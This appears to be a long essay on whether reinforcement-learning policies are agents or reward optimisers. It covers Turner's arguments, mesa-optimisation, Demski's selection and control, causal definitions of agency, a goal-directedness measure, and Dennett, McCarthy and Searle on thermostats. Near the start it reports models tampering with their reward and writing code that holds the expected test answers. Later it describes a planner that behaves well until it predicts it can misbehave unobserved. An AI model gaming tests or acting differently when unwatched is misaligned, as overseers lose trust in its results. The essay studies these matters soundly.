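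Turner later withdrew part of his argument. He had assumed that a system would learn to handle trash before it had any concept of reward. But a language model has read about reward before RL begins, so RL could strengthen computations about reward. He still expects that standard RL won't turn a model into a reward optimiser unless someone deliberately trains it to be one. In support, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which, by his count, a model modified its own reward function in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

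Language models exploit flaws in a task much more often than they tamper with their reward, for example by writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Turner classes this as gaming the specification, which doesn't require a model to care about the reward signal. He acknowledges that different motives can produce the same behaviour and that no one has a reliable test to tell them apart. This weakens his evidence, because a low rate of tampering fits a model that is indifferent to reward but also fits one that pursues reward and has found easier ways to get it.

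For the algorithms he discusses, he is mathematically correct that the form of the update doesn't determine the policy's goal. For the same reason, we can't use the form of the update to rule out reward becoming the goal.

### Systems that look for high returns

Turner used this reasoning against the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Bostrom had written that an RL agent's final goal, insofar as it has one, is to maximise future reward. Some readers replied that he was describing a different kind of algorithm. Bostrom's example was a backgammon program that gradually improves its evaluation of board positions. Such a program chooses its moves using estimates of future reward, as a Q-learning program does.

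This reply shows that some RL systems contain a part that looks for high predicted return, but not that they plan. Bradtke's learned controller for the heated room also chose the action with the best Q-value, yet it amounted to a single multiplication. A Q-function ranks actions by their long-term results without predicting what those results will be. If ranking actions were enough for agency, the room's controller would be an agent, and Turner's distinction would no longer separate it from the driver.

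Model-based systems fit the description better because they predict what happens next. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Its author asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true. AlphaZero became the main example in the dispute.

The argument for treating reward as AlphaZero's target starts from its tree search. The search examines sequences of moves, uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions they lead to, and passes those values back to the present move. If the search could reach the end of every possible game, real wins and losses would replace all the network's estimates, so the network is a kind of cache that saves the program from searching further. Critics also pointed out that when such programs are ahead,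 they will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, because the search counts only winning and losing, not the margin.

Turner replied that searching with a learned evaluation isn't the same as directly optimising the reward signal. The network learned its evaluation from past rewards, so the system might be pursuing something that accompanied them, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree with his critics if the system relied mostly on a search over actual rewards.

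The critics are right about an unlimited search, but Go is far too large for one. AlphaZero stops most of its searches at positions whose value it has to estimate, so errors in the estimates can still affect its choice. On either account, the program predicts the results of several moves and compares them by a score it represents internally. It therefore passes Turner's test for agentic computation, and the disagreement is about its goal.

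Other commenters accepted the arithmetic of REINFORCE but denied that a simple update can produce only simple policies, citing evolution as one counterexample. One, who had taught REINFORCE to students, said that plenty of people already understood reward as a weight on the update. He agreed that people often confuse a system optimised for something with a system that pursues it. But he warned against the opposite mistake of thinking that strengthening rewarded behaviour can never produce a system that optimises. He compared this to inferring that a language model can't be intelligent because it is only trained to predict the next word.

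A later reviewer of Turner's case for the word "policy" says that he has a valid point but takes it too far. The reviewer defines an agent as something that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. A frozen policy may do none of this, but a running RL algorithm may do all of it, so the reviewer thinks that RL and agency are more closely connected than Turner implies. The two largely agree about frozen policies. The reviewer would count a frozen policy as an agent if it could carry out RL on what it observes while it runs, but it is far from obvious that it can.

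### Sparse rewards and distant goals

One argument for connecting RL with planning starts from how little information a reward contains. When a model learns to predict text, the training data supplies the right answer for every word. In RL, a policy may take hundreds of actions before it receives a score, and REINFORCE then multiplies the update for each action by the same number. A commenter on Turner's proposal argued that this leaves training much freer to find unexpected ways of getting a result. To earn any reward, the policy must first take many actions that are useful only for what they lead to, and an internal representation of the goal would help with that. In text prediction, by contrast, training would immediately penalise a model's distant goal whenever it made its next-word predictions less accurate.

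This is a good reason to expect a difference of degree, and it's more specific than anything on Turner's own list. However, the commenter offered no experiment and also expected most RL policies to contain plenty of reactive parts. Delayed reward doesn't require planning either. A program can use value estimates to learn to heat a freezing room before any reward arrives, and the policy it ends up with is still a threshold. Training with sparse reward could produce a planner, but it could just as well produce a long chain of reflexes that happens to end in the right place.

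### Search as the test of an optimiser

Turner's condition needs a more exact statement before anyone can apply it to a network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the trained network is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word that the paper gives as the opposite of "meta".

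The definition depends on the algorithm inside a system, so good results aren't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because a person did the searching when designing the cap. Likewise, the heat pump's rule u = −0.618x is optimal but isn't an optimiser. A thermostat represents its objective explicitly, as a setpoint, but doesn't search. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as an example of a network that does search, using a built-in tree search over predicted states to calculate Q-values. They suggest that training could produce a similar algorithm in a network without a built-in search.

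The distinction matters because a mesa-optimiser could competently pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a policy trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. Developers then put the policy in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. A policy that searches for routes to red things would efficiently reach the wrong objects, while a policy made of narrow habits might get lost, which would be easier to notice and usually less harmful.

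In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is roughly the goal that an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. Every object has one, but a bottle cap's may be no more than "behave like a bottle cap", which predicts nothing new. They expect a system that searches to have a more meaningful behavioural objective, because it selects its outputs to serve one purpose. But they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. Their 2019 definition therefore rests on an assumption about what search does for a system, which they knew they hadn't established.

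### Powerful controllers that don't search

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that the definition leaves out systems that can steer the world powerfully without searching. He separates two kinds of optimisation. Selection means trying many options, evaluating each one and keeping the best, so that only the final choice counts. A program does this when it tests thousands of settings for a network. Control means steering along the one path the system takes, as a heat-seeking missile does. The missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each adjustment changes what it can do next.

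Demski arranges examples in a series from the least agent-like to the most:

| System | How it works | Optimiser under the 2019 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | has no meaningful sensors or actuators; does one job predictably | no |
| Thermostat | senses an error and corrects it | no |
| Plant | responds to its surroundings in complex ways, with no apparent explicit target | no |
| Guided missile | tracks its target with a simple world model and steers by formula | no |
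| Chess program | searches through many moves and evaluates each one | yes |

Demski isn't sure that real missiles work this way, but one could. It would act on a goal and a model of where the target is, yet the 2019 definition would group it with the bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues class plants as bundles of heuristics that evolution selected. Demski points out that plants achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, and he thinks that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, though he doesn't specify where.

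Selection and control often occur inside one another. A chess program is a controller in a real game, where it can't take a move back, but it chooses each move by selection within its model of the game. Selection succeeds if it finds the best option according to the model, while success at control depends on what actually happens. RL training usually works the other way round, with a selection process producing a controller. Demski admits he has no formal definition of the difference and considers that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system.

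His objection affects what safety researchers should look for. A system that plans could behave well until it predicts that it can misbehave without consequences. A controller without search wouldn't plan to do this, but it could still have large, harmful effects on the world. If researchers checked only for search, they might pass a dangerous system because it computed its actions by formula.

### Do searching systems keep their aim?

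A co-author of the 2019 paper replied to Demski with a reason for concentrating on search. Given a very different input, a system that selects will still select something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument.

To test this view on the heated room, suppose a program doesn't store the rule u = −0.618x. At every step it searches through possible pump settings for the present and the next few steps, predicts the resulting temperatures with x′ = x + u, and applies the first setting from the plan with the lowest total cost. If it counts the costs of five steps, including the present one, the setting it chooses is −0.618x to three decimal places. The program therefore responds to every temperature as the fixed rule does, including temperatures that have not occurred before.

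The searching program and the fixed rule also fail in the same way. If someone reverses the pump, so that heating now cools, the real room follows x′ = x − u. The searching program still plans with the old equation, so it chooses u = −0.618x, as the fixed rule does, and the deviation becomes 1.618 times larger at each step. If the pump only loses half its power, feedback still brings the room back to its setpoint in both cases, without any help from the search.

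Search makes a difference once someone corrects the model. Given the equation x′ = x − u, the program immediately finds u = +0.618x and brings the room under control, while the fixed rule needs redesigning or retraining. Similarly, if the owner decides that effort counts ten times as much, a program that plans far enough ahead can use the new objective straight away. Search also helps when a situation is new but the model already covers it. A chess program that relies only on a memorised book of openings has no move to play once its opponent plays a move outside the book, but a program that searches can use the rules of chess in any legal position.

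An engineer in the discussion of Demski's essay argued that people search only when they can't solve the control problem. The best way to heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F is to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough, so nobody needs to try different sequences of "on" and "off". The engineer compared search to estimating the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips, and solving the control problem to using a formula that gives the exact area.

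Demski replied that search works best with a very good model, and chess is the extreme case, with known rules, no chance and no hidden information. The engineer answered that searching through simulated outcomes reflects uncertainty about how to do the mathematics, even when nothing about the world is uncertain. This fits chess well, since the rules determine the best move but nobody has a formula for it.

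Together these points suggest that a controller may fail on new inputs when its rule is approximate, which is a narrower claim than the one about selectors and controllers. An exact rule for a linear room works at any temperature for which the equation holds, even one the controller has never encountered. A trained network usually has only an approximation that worked in training, as we should expect if, as Recht argues, exact solutions are out of reach for nearly every problem beyond the LQR. A search that relies on a learned model or a learned evaluation can also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

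It's also uncertain how far controllers can get without search. A participant in the same discussion doubted that a formula would be enough for a rocket that had to identify its own target and evade countermeasures. But they also noted that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played the complex video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 well with no explicit search built in. Their networks had memory and might have learned to search internally, though the participant thought this unlikely.

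### Recognising search inside a network

A behavioural definition would not require looking inside the network. Alex Flint has proposed one in which an optimising system moves predictably towards a small set of target conditions from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed on the way. A room with a working thermostat meets this definition, so the definition can't be used to separate thermostats from planners.

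The alternative is to look for search itself, but researchers disagree about what counts as search. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) give natural selection and gradient descent as disputed cases, and point out that humans rarely list complete solutions and score them. Someone planning a long trip knows that it will probably involve booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. A chess player may look for threats to deal with before considering whole sequences of moves. A network could similarly search over constraints or parts of a problem, and an investigator looking for a list of candidate moves would miss it.

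NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a part of the network that represents the target, separate from the machinery that uses it. A general search procedure has to accept different targets, as a route planner accepts different destinations. If researchers could find and change such a part, and the network then pursued a different target just as competently, that would be much better evidence of planning than good performance alone. Researchers have already done experiments of this kind on some game-playing networks.

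The design of transformers, the networks behind most language models, also gives reason to doubt that they search very much in a single pass. A transformer computes each word in a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them in one direction. If a search needs the same evaluation step at several depths, the network has to learn a separate copy of it for each. This limit is less severe when a model writes out its working, because it can then continue a search in the text. NicholasKees and janus think transformers might use only a large collection of heuristics within one pass. They think that skill at a game like chess makes search more plausible, but that only examining the network's internal workings could distinguish search from heuristics.

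## The view that the training process is the agent

One way to test whether a system is an agent, without examining its internals, is to change what its actions do and see whether its behaviour adapts. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if it learned that its actions affected the world differently. They conclude that the process of training a policy with RL is an agent, but that the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

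The idea comes from the philosopher Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm sets its price to maximise profit, so it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Just watching the rock block the pipe would not reveal this difference.

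### Events and the rules behind them

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. Going right finds the cheese if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

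pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Going left finds it with probability 0.30. Changing the cheese's usual position reverses the best choice, and changing the ice as well restores it:

| p | q | Going right finds the cheese | Going left finds the cheese | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

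In the last row, the ice usually sends the mouse in the direction opposite to the one it chose, so when the mouse sets off to the right, it tends to reach the cheese on the left.

An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. It can't show that the mouse would choose differently if the cheese were usually somewhere else. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a second one, its mechanism, which represents the rule that determines the first. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slip probability, the mechanism of getting the cheese is the cheese's usual location, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. In this "mechanised" causal model, arrows also run from the other two mechanisms to the decision rule, because the mouse would change its rule if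 either changed.

The model distinguishes changing one event from changing the rule that produces events. Someone could pick up the mouse once and put it in the left-hand square, which leaves the ice as slippery as before, or they could change the ice for every future trial. If the mouse goes through many trials and adjusts its decision rule only between them, it can adapt to a lasting change in the ice, but not to a single push after its rule has settled.

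Kenton and colleagues call a change pre-policy if it comes before the agent selects its policy, so that the agent can take it into account, and post-policy if it comes afterwards. Reversing a heater before training is a pre-policy intervention, while reversing it after deployment is post-policy if the policy is frozen.

### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

An experimenter can use these distinctions to discover agents. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. With the mouse, this would show that the decision rule responds both to the ice and to the cheese's location.

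The experimenter then cuts links to find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its decision rule stops responding to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. The rule stops responding to the cheese's location only when the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, because the mouse then can't affect whether it gets the cheese. From this pattern, the algorithm labels the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese its utility, the quantity that the decision serves. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) later used related causal models to define the intention behind an action and connect it to the agent's reasons for choosing that action.

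Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally after every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. This might be possible in a small simulation, but rarely elsewhere. In an online discussion, a co-author said the work's main value was to clarify concepts, and that no one could yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment.

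### The frozen rule and the retrained one

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. An installed thermostat doesn't change its behavior, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They reach the same conclusion about RL, since most policies would change only if someone retrained them in the new environment.

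In the heated room example, training with an ordinary heat pump produced the frozen rule u = −0.618x. If someone then reverses the pump, the rule multiplies the deviation by 1.618 at every step, so a room that starts 5 degrees too cold is about 21 degrees too cold after three steps.

Now suppose that a program trains from scratch in each room, with all its cost estimates at zero. In each round, it tries a few actions and sets its estimate for each one to the cost it just paid plus the lowest estimated cost from the next deviation onward. This method, called value iteration, produces the following rules:

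| Round | Ordinary pump | Reversed pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u = 0 | u = 0 |
| 2 | u = −0.5x | u = +0.5x |
| 3 | u = −0.6x | u = +0.6x |
| 4 | u = −0.615x | u = +0.615x |
| 5 | u = −0.618x | u = +0.618x |

Nobody tells the program which way the pump works. The training process is identical in both rooms, but it finds opposite rules because the same action has opposite effects. The training process therefore meets the definition of an agent, but the frozen rules it produces do not.

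Some training processes would fail the same test. Bradtke's policy iteration needs a starting rule that already keeps the system stable. If it starts from u = −0.618x in the reversed room, its first update gives u = −5.85x, and it eventually settles on u = −1.618x, which makes the deviation 2.6 times larger at every step. No proportional rule is stable in both rooms, so an engineer would have to notice the reversal and supply a new starting rule. The agent would then be the training process together with the engineer. Whether training counts as an agent therefore depends on the algorithm and on how much of the adaptation is done by people.

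The definition also helps with the dispute about whether a policy pursues reward. If training adapts to whatever earns reward, then reward is the utility of the training process. This is compatible with Turner's point that the resulting policy may pursue something else, or nothing at all.

### How far does the agent extend?

If a thermostat and its designers are parts of one agent, the same seems to apply to almost anything people make and its makers. A bottle cap would be larger if bottles had wider necks, because the manufacturer would have changed it. Evolution raises the same difficulty. When someone asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, a co-author answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. On this account, the reflex gets its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers.

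The definition still excludes a rock in a pipe, since no process would have supplied a different rock if the pipe had been wider. It counts the larger system that includes the bottle cap and its manufacturer as an agent, but not the cap itself. Knowing that the larger system is an agent may not help anyone predict the smaller one, however. For example, a manufacturer's ability to redesign thermostats doesn't affect how well an installed one heats a house tonight.

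Kenton and colleagues consider the creation process important because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from it. Their example is a content recommender, which might push users towards extreme views because extreme users' clicks are easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, based on the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But developers commonly build such models from past clicks. If people start to respond differently to recommendations, the new data changes the model, and training then produces a different policy. The system as a whole can therefore adapt to the way its recommendations influence people, even if each policy is frozen when users encounter it, and someone who examined only the frozen policy could miss this.

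The training process may also contain more than one agent. In actor-critic methods, a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm identifies both as agents. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates, and the actor's is the critic's rating of its action. Neither has reward as its utility, but a simpler diagram that leaves out the critic shows a single agent pursuing reward. The diagrams with and without the critic are both accurate, so even someone who accepts this view may have to choose whether to call the training process one agent or two.

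### When does a system know about a change?

People don't adapt to changes they haven't heard about, so it would be unfair to require this of machines. The definition only covers changes that the system has had a chance to learn about, whether from words, as a person can, or from repeated trials, as the mouse does. Kenton and colleagues require the experimenter to make changes in a form that the policy can respond to, so that their algorithm can detect a decision. A system that doesn't respond may not be an agent, or the experimenter may not have informed it in the right way, so a response is better evidence than a lack of one.

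It can also be hard to say what counts as informing a system. The program that searches for the best pump setting recovers from a reversed pump once someone corrects its equation. Someone could also fix the simpler controller by changing its stored gain from −0.618 to +0.618. The searching program receives a fact about the pump and computes the new setting itself, while the person who edits the gain has already worked out the new rule. It seems reasonable to say that the searching program adapted and that the person replaced the simpler controller's fixed rule. Some frozen planners would then be agents under the causal definition, provided they can receive corrections to their model.

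Training depends on information too, so a program that has stopped exploring may not adapt even if its outer loop is still running.

### Policies with memory

Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy "in general" won't be an agent, which leaves room for exceptions. The most obvious candidate is a policy with memory. If it could detect that heating now makes the room colder, it might reverse its actions without any change to its parameters.

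An appendix to the paper suggests that such a policy should count. It describes a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. Its second choice depends on its first choice and the payout it received. Kenton and colleagues combine the rounds into a single diagram, in which the algorithm's choice appears as a decision and the payout as its utility. The algorithm's code can stay fixed because it only needs to update a record of past payouts. A frozen network that kept and used such a record in its memory would do the same.

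Frozen parameters alone don't show that a policy isn't an agent. One has to test whether experience changes its responses appropriately when the effects of its actions change. One could object that the policy of a frozen network with memory is its complete rule for responding to every possible history, and that this rule stays the same. But the bandit algorithm and any other learning program with fixed code also have an unchanging rule of this kind, so if the objection excluded these networks, it would exclude RL training too.

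### Degrees of adaptation

Later work by several of the same researchers no longer draws a sharp line between agents and everything else. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, who waters his grass because this makes it green. If his grass needed less water, he would probably water it less. They propose measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to such changes, how many kinds of change it can handle, and whether it can adapt to a new goal.

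They also borrow Dennett's division of agents into those that adapt by evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A species may grow warmer fur over many generations, but a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The division partly answers the worry about bottle caps and thermostats, because one can specify how long a system has to adapt. A thermostat can't adapt to a reversed heater in an evening, but its manufacturer might produce one that can if given a few years.

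The essay calls trained policies agents more readily than the 2022 paper does. It lists RL policies among its examples of agents and places even thermostats on the scale, below fish and humans. It suggests that language models probably belong at the highest level, which is learning from others, because people can teach them things in a prompt. However, that is a claim about a type of behaviour, and the essay reports no test in which the effects of a model's actions changed.

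Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the causal definition and add to it. The group, from IBM Research, says that a system has "functional agency" if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each ability comes in degrees:

| System | Model of outcomes | How it adapts |
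|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | none of its own | not at all |
| Language model | correlations between prompts and responses | uses its context |
| Self-driving car | predicts the effects of steering and braking | uses its context |
| Advanced robotic gripper | predicts the effects of its grasp | updates its parameters |
| Human | imagines how things might have gone | reflects on and revises how it learns |

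The gripper can partly compensate when one of its fingers becomes less responsive, so in RL terms its outer loop keeps running while it is in use. Miehling and colleagues assigned these levels by argument, without testing the systems, so the table clarifies their definition more than it establishes facts about language models. Their definition is also stricter because it requires a model of outcomes. Evolution fails this requirement because it adapts species without representing what any change will do. A model-free training process might fail too, depending on whether a table of value estimates counts as representing outcomes.

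*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws a similar line without using causal diagrams. It defines an agent as a system with a "policy generator", which works out what to do from goals, observations, memory and available capabilities. It excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages software on a group of computers, because the operator's policy is fixed. A language model that runs in a loop and pursues a user's objective can qualify, and in that case the generator would be in the deployed system instead of the training process.

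None of these definitions requires a system to choose its own goals. Miehling and colleagues explicitly limit functional agency to choosing the means. Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that feedback explains how a system pursues an active target, but not how it selects which of several possible targets to activate. RL training pursues a target without selecting it, since developers choose the reward and decide when training begins.

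### Measuring goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also helped to develop a numerical measure of goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random.

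For a single choice, a system that pursues a goal with skill β takes action a with a probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the utility to expect from that action. Writing π_β(a) for this probability and n for the number of options,

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

where the average is over the actions that the system really takes. Suppose the mouse can now see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that action a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random choice it is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

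In experiments on a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, policies scored lower as they acted more randomly. The score for the grid's own reward was 2.4 when one action in ten was random and about 0.001 when eight in ten were. Optimal policies also generally scored lower when the goal was easier to reach. Their score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the goal grew from one square to three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues say the score generally declined because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. They also warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

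MEG can give a frozen policy the highest possible score, because it measures what the policy does, not whether the policy would adapt. Suppose someone changes the maze so that heading towards the cheese always takes the mouse to the opposite side. A mouse with a frozen rule never reaches the cheese, but its score stays at 0.69, since an infinitely negative β predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy which consistently defeats a goal scores as high as one that achieves it, and suggest making the score negative for such policies. A negative score would show that the mouse fails, but not whether it could learn to do better. The researchers also suggest that running the measure in altered environments might bring it closer to the causal definition.

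### The choice of variables

MacDermott and colleagues criticise the earlier paper for never defining which variables are mechanisms. One can draw the same causal model of the mouse with or without them, and the algorithm finds an agent only when the diagram labels them. MEG doesn't need these labels, but it still depends on which variables one chooses. A deterministic policy measured against its own actions gets the maximum score whatever it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be informative.

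Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. They imagine a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer that will give correct readings. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the reading, the blueprint is the decision, but if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. The same could happen with the heated room. Someone who compared only the finished policies from the two rooms would see that the pump settings depended on the direction of the pump, and might conclude that each setting was a decision. They would need to reverse the pump after training to discover that the policy itself doesn't adapt.

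*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects more generally that such approaches model agents from the outside. It argues that predicting behaviour is different from explaining the causal mechanisms that produce it. The objection applies more clearly to MEG than to the 2022 definition, which requires experiments on causes. Even those experiments don't show whether a system adapts by planning, by trial and error, or because an engineer intervened.

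Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), including Jonathan Richens, another author of the 2022 paper, go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that even whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour one chooses to count. A policy that responds differently to different temperatures is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if its response to the same temperature has to change. By the looser standard, a thermostat adapts every time it switches off the heat, even though it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

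## The view that the answer depends on how the system is described

If a thermostat adapts by one standard and not by another, whether it is an agent may also depend on how one describes it. By the early 1980s, Dennett and the computer scientist John McCarthy had both defended views of this kind, holding that people may describe a machine in terms of beliefs and goals when this helps predict it. Both used the thermostat as the simplest case.

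### Dennett's intentional stance

Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move from the physics of its circuits. Dennett calls this the physical stance. They could also take the design stance and predict the move from its program, assuming the machine has no faults. In practice they usually ask what a player who knows the rules and wants to win would do. This is the intentional stance, which Dennett describes in the magazine Philosophy Now as interpreting an object as an agent with beliefs, desires and rationality. He also applies it to a thermostat, which "wants" a certain temperature and regularly updates its "belief" about the present one.

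Dennett (1981) describes two opposing views of belief in *True Believers*. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is an internal matter of fact about which observers can only make educated guesses. On the other view, which he calls interpretationism, asking whether someone has a belief is more like asking whether they have style or talent.

Dennett tries to keep something of both views by letting observers choose whether to take the intentional stance while treating the success of its predictions as objective. He imagines a Martian who predicts human behaviour purely by physics, and an Earthling who hears a woman on the telephone and predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The prediction comes true whichever route the car takes, which would seem miraculous to the Martian. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces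 the passage in which Dennett concludes that human affairs contain patterns that hold despite physical variations of this sort.

### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that it is legitimate to say a program "knows" or "wants" something if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. The statement is useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. It may help even someone who has the complete program listing, because they usually can't observe the program's current state, and a full simulation might be a billion times too slow.

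McCarthy writes B(s, p) to mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. One could assign beliefs to any machine in many ways, so he gives criteria for a good assignment. Beliefs should come from observation or follow from other beliefs, and they should be as consistent as possible. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy also prefers the shortest list of beliefs that accounts for the behaviour, so he assigns none to stones, which "don't change and don't behave".

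He applies this to a thermostat that turns the heat on one degree below its setting, turns it off one degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The simplest assignment gives the thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It gives the thermostat no beliefs about anything else, even whether the heat is on. The thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the people describing it.

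McCarthy admits that one can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he makes the claim partly to provoke. He sees a modest benefit in ascribing them, because the same three beliefs fit thermostats with quite different mechanisms. They also helped him think about a fault in his own house. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed that the room was cold, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was wrong; a valve had stuck, so the controller couldn't turn off the hot water. McCarthy sees no reason to say that the system knew it had failed, but he imagines a more advanced one that would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they hadn't.

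### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought this was a mistake about what beliefs are. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) describes a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in it by following rules for matching symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program with the right outputs isn't enough for understanding.

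Searle accepts that people say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature. He thinks they say this because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that the metaphor doesn't show that the tool perceives anything. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and he argues that a "hunk of metal on the wall" can't have beliefs of this kind. If it could, telephones and adding machines would have beliefs too, and a theory of the mind could no longer explain how minds differ from livers. He insists that this difference must be intrinsic to the system, because otherwise anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds.

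McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never claimed that all machines have beliefs. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about it, which excludes telephones and light switches but sometimes includes thermostats. For example, if an adult tells a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child can work out that the furnace will go off. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which a number system should include even though nobody would need one to handle them.

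McCarthy's condition answers the part about hurricanes, since asking what a hurricane wants doesn't improve the forecast. It doesn't answer Searle's demand for something intrinsic, because it still refers to what some observer knows. But Searle says himself that he is asserting, not arguing, that thermostats have no beliefs. The question about RL doesn't require settling this disagreement, because an engineer can predict what a policy will do without deciding whether it has beliefs in Searle's literal sense.

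### Comparing the descriptions by Bayes' rule

Neither Dennett nor McCarthy gives a way to measure how much a goal-based description helps. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose one. They describe a "device" directly, by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by the goal that it pursues. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and calculates how probable the outputs were under each type of description. Let M_d be the probability under the device descriptions, averaged over all the devices that the observer considers, and M_g the probability under the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals. If the observer thinks at the start that the two types are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

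P(agent | behaviour) = ½M_g / (½M_d + ½M_g) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Suppose a thermostat has two possible readings, "too cold" and "too warm", and two actions, "on" and "off". An observer sees each reading five times, and the thermostat acts correctly all ten times.

The device description is a table with one entry for each reading. Before seeing any data, the observer treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for p, the probability that the device turns on when the room is too cold. The chance of five "on" actions in a row is then the average of p⁵, which is 1/6. The same holds for five "off" actions in a warm room, so M_d = 1/6 × 1/6 = 0.0278.

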